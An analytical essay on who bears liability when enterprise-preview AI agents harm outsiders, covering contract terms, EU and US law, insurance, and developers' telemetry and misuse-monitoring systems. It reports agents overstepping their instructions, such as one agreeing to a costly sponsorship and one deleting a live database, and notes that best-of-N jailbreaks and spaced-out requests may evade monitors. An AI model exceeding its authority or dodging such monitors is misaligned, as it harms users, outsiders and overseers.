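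Anthropic excludes all liability to private users as far as the law allows. Where the law does not allow this, Anthropic caps its liability at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater.

The customer tier makes less difference with OpenAI's agents. The clause on dots makes businesses and private subscribers alike responsible for what the agent does, shares and buys. A bank may be better able to supervise an agent than someone paying $20 a month, but OpenAI expects both to decide how much supervision a task needs.

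### Preview terms

OpenAI's preview terms apply to any feature it offers as an alpha, preview, early-access or beta release, so they covered dots when Enterprise workspaces first got dots as a beta in September 2026. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain a similar clause, and Google Cloud lists the AI services for which it offers extra indemnities. The table compares what each company owes a business customer.

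| Provider | Finished product | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Liability up to 12 months' fees; cover for intellectual-property claims (May 2025 agreement) | "As-is"; no indemnity; no liability |
| Anthropic | Liability up to 12 months' fees; cover for intellectual-property claims | "As-is"; no indemnity; liability up to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| Google Cloud | Liability cap tied to 12 months' fees; extra indemnity for listed AI services | Does not count as one of Google's "Services"; the extra indemnity for models on the Vertex AI interface covers only generally available versions |

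OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026, but according to ConductAtlas, the new version still contained the sentence denying all liability for beta services in July. In the older version, OpenAI also warned that beta services had not gone through the same security measures and audits as its finished ones. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore owe customers the least while a feature is in beta, which is also when they know the least about how it behaves. For Google, the table shows a clear reduction only in the indemnity.

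Losing the indemnity matters less in accidents than the lower caps do, because the indemnity covers only intellectual property. A company that pays Anthropic $500,000 a year could recover up to that amount for some failures of a finished product, but no more than $1,000 for those of a preview. If each of the 40 uncaught enterprise failures in the earlier example affected a different customer, a developer using Anthropic's preview terms would owe its customers at most $40,000 of the $800,000 lost in a month. Under OpenAI's preview terms, it would owe them nothing. Outsiders have not signed these terms, so the law decides what they can claim.

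The cap in Anthropic's consumer terms makes no exception for previews. If the law prevented Anthropic from excluding liability, a private subscriber who had paid $200 a month for six months could claim up to $1,200, which is more than any business could claim for a preview under the standard terms.

Developers have some justification for these terms. A business can decline a preview, and one that accepts has been warned. The developer can also change or withdraw a preview more easily than a finished product, which makes it easier to switch off a dangerous function quickly. In OpenAI's agreement, for example, customers could terminate if an update materially reduced what a service could do, but not if the update affected a beta feature. And if developers had to pay for every failure in a preview, they might run fewer previews and learn about the same flaws after general release.

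However, the developer also decides when a preview ends. It can therefore extend its lower liability by keeping the preview label on a widely used agent, even if customers have come to depend on the agent for real work.

### Terms written for supervised tools

Other companies also make users responsible for what their AI tools produce. In May 2026, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents from nine providers of coding assistants and agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers separately reviewed the documents' terms on ownership, responsibility, data and automated use, then discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

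All nine providers gave users rights in the output or let them keep rights in their content, but made them responsible for checking the output and for any legal consequences. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, required users of its Copilot coding assistant to ensure that its suggestions broke no law and did not infringe anyone's intellectual property or privacy. Google let users keep rights in their content and included standard disclaimers.

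The providers differed more on who pays. Replit required users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of its platform. Cursor asked users to indemnify it against claims arising from unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submitted, and JetBrains asked them to do so for claims about their inputs and outputs. Anthropic capped its liability, while OpenAI offered to indemnify enterprise customers, provided they used its safety features.

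Treude mainly doubts that delegation should be treated as ordinary use. It makes sense to hold programmers responsible for a suggested line of code they accept, because they had a chance to read it. But an agent may plan, write, test and deploy a change without anyone reading it. Treude suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and deploying the result. This would require records of the agent's steps to trace a failure to the stage where it began.

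People are also unlikely to perform a duty they have never seen. Treude notes that products rarely show users these obligations while they work, and that programmers may see the terms only when they create an account. In a large company, the employees who run the agent are probably even less likely to have seen the terms, because a lawyer or purchasing manager agrees to the contract.

The study is limited as evidence about enterprise customers because its findings are preliminary and several of its documents, including Anthropic's, are general or consumer terms. Its Amazon document dates from 2023. The study also predates OpenAI's clause on dots, which addresses agents directly but keeps the arrangement that Treude questions. Under that clause, the user remains responsible for everything, even though dots work between conversations, when the user may not be watching.

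### Whether contracts make customers more careful

Releasing agents under business contracts first has advantages, though each is limited. The developer knows who its customers are and can punish them, and customers can negotiate the terms or refuse the feature.

A business that has signed a contract is easier to trace than an anonymous account and has more to lose if the developer cuts it off. But the developer would also lose that customer's revenue, so it may be quicker to punish an individual subscriber, who pays less.

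In February 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped private subscribers from using their Claude logins in outside agents such as OpenClaw, and changed its terms to forbid it. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026), subscription access had cost about a tenth of the normal rate for such use. Anthropic could identify the breach from the logins and block it, which protected its revenue. A company that fails to supervise its agent is harder to catch, and the developer has less to gain from punishing it while it keeps paying.

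Sanctions against a careless enterprise might not become public. OpenAI and Anthropic send contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, and a suspended company has little reason to announce its suspension. A lack of public cases would therefore be poor evidence that developers never enforce these duties, but sanctions can't deter other customers who don't hear about them.

Some large buyers can negotiate. In a version of its terms for the US government, Anthropic agreed that federal customers need to comply only with federal law when carrying out their duties under its data-processing addendum. But governments often can't legally accept standard terms, so this is weak evidence of what a medium-sized company could get. A customer may also use its bargaining power to get a higher liability cap for itself, which would not make the agent safer for outsiders.

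Refusing a preview is simpler, and it prevents harm directly. OpenAI's agreement let customers decide whether to use beta services, and administrators can keep many agent features switched off. A company can wait until others have found the worst faults, but a preview only works if some companies go first.

A commercial agreement with OpenAI is not enough to get access to its riskiest security models. Customers who want GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for tasks such as testing whether an attack on a computer system would work, must also apply for approval. OpenAI considers who they are, what they plan to do and what risks that involves, and it can turn down paying customers.

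## Who pays when someone outside the contract is harmed

OpenAI can turn down customers it doesn't trust, but the people whose records a customer holds have no say in whether that customer gets an agent. If the agent harms them, who pays depends on the law.

Suppose a mortgage broker is trying out an agent in preview. An employee asks it to send a client's loan file to the client's accountant, but the agent picks the wrong address and sends her payslips, bank statements and a letter about her health to a stranger. A fraudster gets hold of the file, poses as her bank and tricks her out of $4,000. She also spends $300 on credit monitoring and worries for months about who has read the letter. She is an outsider because her contract with the broker is about a mortgage and nobody asked her about the agent.

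### The broker's responsibility for its agent

The client will probably go to the broker first, since she may not know which company developed the agent. She could accuse the broker of *negligence*, causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe two kinds of negligence in American law that might apply. A company can be negligent in selecting an agent without checking what it was suited for, or in supervising it. Both are easier to allege when the feature is a preview, because the developer has usually warned the customer that it is unfinished.

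She might also argue that the broker must pay even if it was careful. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a human assistant had carelessly misaddressed the file, the broker would be liable. This rule is harder to apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that American law defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. A program can't agree to anything. Gabison and Xian still think negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous, because their work increasingly resembles a service.

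The broker is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites California's AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. The broker could still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else caused the loss.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after their trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

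An agent can also commit a company to a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows an electronic agent to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the broker's customer-service agent offered the client $5,000 to settle her complaint and she accepted, the broker might have to pay.

The outcome is less clear when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. The other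 side would reply that it had no way of knowing what Heyneman had told his agent.

### Recovering money and compensation for worry

Even if the broker was clearly careless, the client may recover little in an American court. Her $4,300 is a *purely financial loss*, one that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Courts in common-law countries usually don't award damages for such losses in negligence cases, partly because a single mistake can cost many people money. One exception is negligent misstatement, for which Moffatt recovered.

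The client may have a better claim in contract if the broker promised to keep her file confidential. If the file also contained her former husband's payslips, he would have no contract with the broker to rely on. He would need an exception to the rule or a privacy statute that covers his loss, and those statutes differ from state to state.

Both would do better in the European Union. Its data protection law, the GDPR, lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation mishandles their personal data. The organisation that decides how to use the data must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

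On 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court decided a case much like this one, except that a person sent the message. An employee of Quirin Privatbank in Germany meant to write to a job applicant about his salary demands but sent the message to one of the applicant's former colleagues. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the court allowed compensation for worry and annoyance. It also considered whether the degree of fault affects the amount, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025). An applicant must still prove his distress, and a court may award less for a few months of worry than a lawyer costs.

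The GDPR seldom moves the loss on to the developer. A developer that handles data on a customer's instructions is liable only if it departs from those instructions or breaks the duties the GDPR places on such suppliers. The broker's lawyers could argue that the agent departed from the instructions by using the wrong address. The developer would answer that the broker's own account sent the email. If the developer wins, the broker can claim against it only under their contract, and preview terms leave very little to recover.

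### The EU's new liability for defective software

The client could try to sue the developer directly under *product liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) extends this liability to software. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, this includes AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products supplied in the course of business even if they are free, so a free preview offered to businesses would count.

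Any individual who suffers one of the listed kinds of damage can claim, with or without a contract, while companies can't. But the list leaves out most of what happened to the broker's client, as the table shows.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The client loses $4,000 to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A stranger reads her file | No, although she may have a GDPR claim |
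| She worries for months | No, unless she develops a medically recognised illness |
| An agent deletes her family photographs | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if she has a backup |
| An agent deletes the broker's client database | No, because the broker uses the data professionally |
| A machine under an agent's control injures her | Yes, including lost income and medical costs |

Because of these limits, a developer that starts with enterprises faces less liability under the directive during the preview than one that starts with the public, even when the expected losses are larger. An agent working inside a company mostly handles professional data and money, and the directive covers neither. If an agent deletes a consumer's private files, the developer may have to pay, but a company that loses its whole database has no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points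 out that the directive does not cover lost money, and JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their bank credentials will bear any losses themselves.

The directive is much more useful to someone whose loss is on the list. Suppose the leak of the health letter causes the client to develop a depressive illness, which a doctor diagnoses. She must prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the agent was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, the court must also presume it once she has shown that it is likely. The developer may rebut either presumption.

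The developer can't rely on its preview terms against her, because the directive bars contracts from limiting or excluding what an injured person can claim. It also can't reduce her compensation by pointing out that the broker gave the agent too much access, since a third party's mistake doesn't lessen a manufacturer's liability. The developer and the broker can still agree between themselves who ultimately bears the cost, so an indemnity could pass some of it to the broker.

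The broker may also count as a manufacturer. Anyone who puts their name or trademark on a product and presents themselves as its maker is liable in the same way as the company that built it. That could include firms that use OpenAI's Presence, if their callers deal with an agent under the firm's brand. The injured person could then claim the full amount from either company.

A preview can weaken one of the developer's defences. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software that the developer still controls, the relevant time extends beyond the release date. A developer might use this defence for the first failure of an entirely new kind, but not after a preview has exposed the flaw. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, so preview customers' reports can give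 it a legal reason to repair the feature. The developer's own ignorance of a flaw is no defence if others could have found it.

### When the directive takes effect

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May. Older products stay under the 1985 law. If a developer gives an old chatbot the power to send emails, the upgraded version may count as a new product if the change is substantial. A change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

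Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, in the second week of October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria had finished consulting on a draft, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

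A delay matters because one private party generally can't sue another under a directive until the state has adopted it. An Austrian client may have to rely on the old law, interpreted as far as possible in line with the new one. The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products.

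In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want it back, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, argues that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it doesn't give the broker's client a general right to recover her $4,000.

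### Suing the developer in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU directive, and most of the relevant law is state law. Anyone harmed by a defective product can usually claim against any company in its supply chain, as Gabison and Xian explain. But courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, and for a service the injured person normally has to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, over the death of a teenager. The ruling came early in the case, and because it concerned a death, it doesn't help someone whose loss is purely financial.

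A claimant in negligence must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Yao observes that neither the developer nor the user can predict an agent's exact steps, but that some scholars would ask only whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. The client has a strong case under that test, because it is well known that emails can go to the wrong address.

Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to decide who is to blame. They would check whether a person had set the goal, whether the harmful step served it, whether the agent had permission to take that step, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without asking. In the broker's case, the employee had set the goal, sending the email served it, and the agent had permission to send emails. But the agent crossed a high-risk boundary by sending private records to someone outside the firm without asking for confirmation.

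Yao compares this situation to hiring an independent contractor, where the client sets the goal and the contractor chooses the method. Clients generally don't pay for a contractor's wrongs. But software can't pay, so Yao would place liability on whoever developed or deployed the agent without suitable limits. This protects the employee but doesn't settle how to split the payment between the developer, who built the agent, and the broker, who decided what it could reach. If the broker had knowingly switched off an approval step, Yao would count that against the broker.

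Developers might find a better defence in prescription drug law, where a drug maker that adequately warns the doctor has often done enough, even if it never warned the patient. A developer could similarly argue that its duty ended when it told the broker about the preview's weaknesses. Yao accepts a version of this argument for lawyers and doctors who use AI, provided the system gives them the information they need to check its answers. But a doctor decides whether a drug is suitable for each patient. A broker's administrator who turns on an agent for the whole firm makes no such decision about each client, so a general warning should count for less.

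Legislators have so far not settled how to divide responsibility. AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't specify who pays. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which may prevent some harm but doesn't compensate anyone. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but these would not cover an email sent to the wrong person.

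### What the insurers pay for

If the broker has to compensate the client, it will turn to its insurers. A general liability policy usually covers injuries and property damage, but many American policies exclude the disclosure of personal information. A cyber policy is more likely to help. It may pay for investigating the leak, notifying clients and defending claims, though some policies cover only break-ins, and this leak did not involve one. Professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's work, might also apply.

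Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks, while others are starting to sell it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for professional and directors' liability policies. Since 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, has sold policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A broker might therefore be well covered or not covered at all, depending on a clause it may not have read.

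Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check whether their product, cyber and professional insurance policies match the new directive, which extends what they can be liable for to include software, lost data and psychological injury. That advice applies to the developer and to a broker that puts its own brand on an agent.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no better rights than the customer had. If the broker accepted preview terms under which the developer owes nothing, the broker's insurer will probably recover nothing from the developer either. But an insurer that pays the injured client takes over her claim against the developer, which those terms can't limit under the EU directive. This helps the insurer only if the directive covers her loss.

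### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the accidents.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and misaddressed files cost each firm's clients an average of $2,000 a year. A firm could prevent this by paying someone $5,000 a year to check every outgoing file, which is more than the harm it would avoid. The developer could add an automatic check of the recipient against the file for $300,000 a year, or $300 per firm. If the check worked every time, it would prevent $2 million of harm a year, so a developer liable for that harm would add it. If the firms were liable instead, they would pay the claims rather than hire people to check,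 and no single firm would gain enough to fund the automatic check.

Gabison and Xian make this case for the developer's liability more generally. Users may find it hard to notice a defect in an agent, and those who do may be unable to change how it works. That was true of EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

The answer changes when the harm results from overly broad permissions. If the broker let the agent open every client's file when it needed only one, an administrator could have restricted its access in minutes. The developer can't know which files each employee needs. It can make narrow access the default, but the customer may have good reasons to widen it.

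Developers also object that they can't predict how customers will use an agent, so liability would expose them to risks they can't price. Gabison and Xian suggest that once the law makes clear who is liable, developers and customers could divide the risk by contract. They rely on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is initially liable. That may work between a developer and a bank, but the bank's client isn't part of the bargain. If the law doesn't let her recover her loss, both companies can save money by not preventing it.

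The best rule is probably to let outsiders claim the full loss from either company, and have the companies divide it according to who could have prevented the failure. The EU directive comes close to this for injuries and private data, at least where the broker counts as a manufacturer. If it were extended to all financial losses, one faulty update could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once. Extending it only to private individuals whose records leak would cover the broker's client without making the developer liable for all lost profits.

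### Whether starting with enterprises is fair to outsiders

A reasonable argument for releasing to enterprises first is that they can take responsibility. They have lawyers to read the warnings and often have the money or insurance to pay for mistakes. If a private subscriber's agent sent a friend's medical letter to a stranger, the friend might win in court but find that the subscriber couldn't pay. The GDPR would probably not help, because it exempts purely personal and household activities. The friend could be better protected if the agent belonged to a company.

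The customer gets these advantages, but the losses may fall on someone else. A patient doesn't choose the software a hospital uses. An employee whose personnel file passes through an agent can't easily object without risking their job. Customers of the car-rental firms that used PocketOS had no reason to know the company existed. Telling these people about a preview would be honest, but it would help them only if they could opt out and still get treatment, wages or a car.

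Zhang and Xu (*Delegation Rights*, 2026) reach a related conclusion with an economic model of agents that operate a user's online accounts. In the model, the company that provides the agent spends too little on safety because it bears only part of the cost when something goes wrong. Other users and the people the agent deals with bear some of the rest. The model is about who controls access to online platforms, and its simulations don't measure any real dispute, but the same incentive exists when an enterprise and a developer agree on a preview that puts clients at risk.

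Lack of consent alone can't settle the matter. Pedestrians never agree to the risks of traffic, and most people accept this partly because drivers must carry insurance that pays the people they injure. Enterprise previews have no comparable requirement, and much of the harm they are likely to cause is financial, the kind against which the law protects outsiders least. Zhang and Xu propose giving agents a protected right of access to platforms only if the agents meet standards for security, auditing and accountability. A developer could similarly limit its previews to companies that carry insurance for agent failures and promise to compensate outsiders for financial losses as well as injuries. The broker would then need to obtain such a policy before its agent could open the client's file.

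## What the developer can see of each customer's use

If the mortgage broker's agent sends a loan file to the wrong address, an insurer may pay the client, but only the developer can change how the agent picks addresses. The developer first has to learn of the mistake and see what led to it. That depends on its *telemetry*, the records of use that reach it, which range from counts and safety flags to full prompts and actions.

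### From the prompt to the log

ChatGPT agent, which ChatGPT Work replaced, shows how much of a session a developer can record. If the broker's employee had asked it to email the file, the agent would have opened a browser on OpenAI's virtual computer and taken screenshots so that the model could see the page. The model would have chosen an action, such as typing an address, and the virtual computer would have carried it out. If the employee had taken over the browser to enter a password, the screenshots would have stopped until the agent had control again. OpenAI kept the chat, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems.

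With that record, an OpenAI engineer could find the address the agent used and the page it was looking at, but couldn't tell that the address was wrong. OpenAI can't see that the file went to a stranger instead of the accountant, so it would probably learn of the mistake only if somebody complained.

The employer could see less. Enterprise customers could get logs of their employees' conversations through the Compliance API, but these logs left out the agent's individual actions, such as clicks and requests to other apps. The broker's compliance officer could have read the employee's request but not learned from the logs where the file went.

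Other companies hold parts of the record too. When an agent passes data to an outside service, that service's retention rules apply, as OpenAI warns businesses that connect its models to other tools. To work out how one email was misdirected, an investigator might need the developer's transcript, the broker's file permissions and the email provider's delivery log.

### What each party keeps

OpenAI keeps two kinds of record when businesses build on its models through its API. *Abuse monitoring logs* can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated safety checks. *Application state* is the data a feature must store to continue a task. In OpenAI's interface for agents, this data is kept until the customer deletes it.

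Under *zero data retention*, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. Customers need the developer's approval for this. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and may keep a Claude Code session for up to two years if it flags a breach of policy. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law.

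Many companies buy models through a *cloud reseller* instead of directly from the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude and OpenAI models through its Bedrock service, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes what AWS stores. For private users, the data retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent.

| Customer | Who keeps it | What and how long | Human review | Training |
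|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private subscriber | Developer | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent sessions until deleted, then up to 90 days. Anthropic: chats until deleted, then up to 30 days; flagged ones up to 2 years | OpenAI: authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters or model improvement | Depends on the user's settings |
| Private subscriber | Reseller, administrator | Nothing, as neither is involved | None | None |
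| Standard business | Developer | OpenAI: monitoring logs up to 30 days. Anthropic: at least 30 days for its most capable models | Anthropic: approved reviewers, for example when software flags content | Not without the customer's permission |
| Standard business | Reseller | AWS: all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but only flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, up to 30 days | AWS staff may read flagged Claude traffic | The developer doesn't receive it |
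| Standard business | Administrator | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent conversations without individual actions; the customer can set the period | The customer's own staff | None |
| Zero data retention | Developer | No prompts or outputs, apart from the exceptions above | OpenAI: suspected abuse images | Not without the customer's permission |
| Zero data retention | Reseller | AWS: no stored Fable 5 or 5.1 traffic for eligible customers until 31 December 2026, apart from suspected abuse images | Those images | The developer doesn't receive it |
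| Zero data retention | Administrator | Whatever the customer chooses to log | The customer's own staff | None |

Private subscribers' records can also last much longer than the table shows. If subscribers let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep copies without their names for up to five years. Even if they opt out of training, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to get better at detecting harmful content or to do safety research, according to the privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes.

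A bank with security staff and tested backups looks like a sensible first customer for a risky agent, but it is also the kind of customer most likely to insist on zero retention. In the earlier example, enterprise users took 10 million consequential actions a month and the agent failed in 100 of them. If 80% of those actions came from zero-retention customers, the developer would have transcripts of only about 20 failures. Those would all come from firms that were less strict about their data and perhaps less careful in other ways.

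Agents make zero data retention harder to maintain because many of them need stored data to work. OpenAI's interface for agents is not eligible for it. For customers with zero retention, Anthropic switches off Claude Code features that have to store prompts, and its zero-retention agreements don't cover beta products unless both sides agree otherwise. A bank invited to a preview may have to accept retention or stay out. If the cautious banks stay out, a preview meant for careful enterprises will mostly attract the firms least worried about their data.

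### The dispute over the 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying system, but Fable has extra safeguards and is widely available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for both, which forced many customers to choose between the new models and the zero retention they had on older ones. Nothing changed for private subscribers, because Anthropic was already keeping their chats.

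*Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic keeps records because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A state's espionage campaign might also consist of requests that each look ordinary. This is a good argument for keeping records to catch deliberate misuse, but it applies less well to accidents, since an agent can send a file to the wrong person in a single short session.

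At launch, AWS told customers that once they accepted retention, their data would leave its "data and security boundary". Securosis, which analyses cloud security, complained that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and was passing its customers' data to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that security tools monitoring Bedrock activity would miss the change unless staff added a new source of events. AWS then advised customers to use Fable 5 in separate projects and keep their other work under zero retention. It has since changed the arrangement so that retained data stays with AWS and its own staff carry out any human review. AWS now labels the old setting, which shared data with the developer, as "legacy".

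Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

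OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told Axios that somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Together, the questions could point to a planned attack. But OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it announced Private Safety Processing, promising to detect patterns across requests without letting its staff read them.

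Anthropic softened its data retention rule in September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Claude Fable 5.1, as The Stack reported, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since extended this temporary option to Fable 5.2, released in November. The option covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

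Both systems are still reaching customers in stages. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September and has published a technical white paper on it. Anthropic aims to make its system broadly available in the autumn, according to its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. It has also published a technical white paper about its June rule. AWS still describes customer-held keys and storage as planned, and says it will again keep all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days once the temporary option ends on 31 December.

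OpenAI's promise of zero retention also has limits, so in practice the two companies' retention policies differ less than they seemed to in August. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers if it tells them in writing. It then keeps their content encrypted on infrastructure it manages, without human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. It also limits zero retention in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security customers.

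### How the new systems check records

Under Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the records and OpenAI's software checks them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises companies on AI, describes much of the process from OpenAI's guide for customers:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account.
2. A safety classifier picks out suspicious exchanges, and a sampling rule selects some others.
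3. The system encrypts each selected prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they must stay for 30 days.
4. OpenAI keeps an index showing where each record is, but no copy. If the customer adds its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the record.
5. Automated software reads related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
6. OpenAI receives the category and severity of any alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it.

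OpenAI can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that thinks the alert is mistaken can appeal and may choose to share the relevant exchanges, but OpenAI's staff can't open them on their own initiative. OpenAI is also developing a version for customers who prefer to keep the records on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

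Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers keep the records. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records can sit in the customer's Amazon, Google or Microsoft storage, under the customer's own keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that somebody has stolen an employee's login. Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review independently of one another.

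OpenAI has said its staff learn the flag's category and severity, whereas Anthropic says nobody there reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's customers therefore have to provide their own staff to handle alerts. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is. An attacker who spaced requests far enough apart might escape it.

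In both systems, the developer's software has to unlock the records to read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the approach is technically feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

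### What developers can learn without transcripts

Developers use telemetry to catch misuse, investigate accidents and estimate how often an agent fails. When the records stay with the customer, catching misuse suffers least, because both companies designed their systems for it. The customer may investigate a stolen login better than the developer can, because its security staff know which employees work at night and can cancel the login within minutes.

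A flag is much less useful when the customer is the one misusing the agent. If a fraudulent firm passes the developer's checks and gets an enterprise contract, a warning that only the firm can read will not stop it, though OpenAI could still act on the flag's category and severity. Anthropic's real-time classifiers should still catch the more obvious requests. Attackers who spread their work across several companies' accounts may be harder to catch, because the software would have to compare records that different firms hold under different keys.

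Accidents are harder to investigate from flags. A search for cyberattacks or stolen logins is unlikely to pick up the broker's misaddressed email, so Private Safety Processing would probably save the exchange only if the sampling rule selected it. Even then, the record could expire before the client traced the fraud to the email.

The systems may catch some accidents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop, and Anthropic mentions agents that behave destructively on their own. An agent that deleted a live database, as one did at PocketOS, might set off an alert. But OpenAI would learn only the category and severity. Its engineers would also need to know that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, because that is the behaviour they would have to change. According to Gogia, OpenAI has only the alert, and the details of the case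 stay with the customer. The customer can choose whether to share them.

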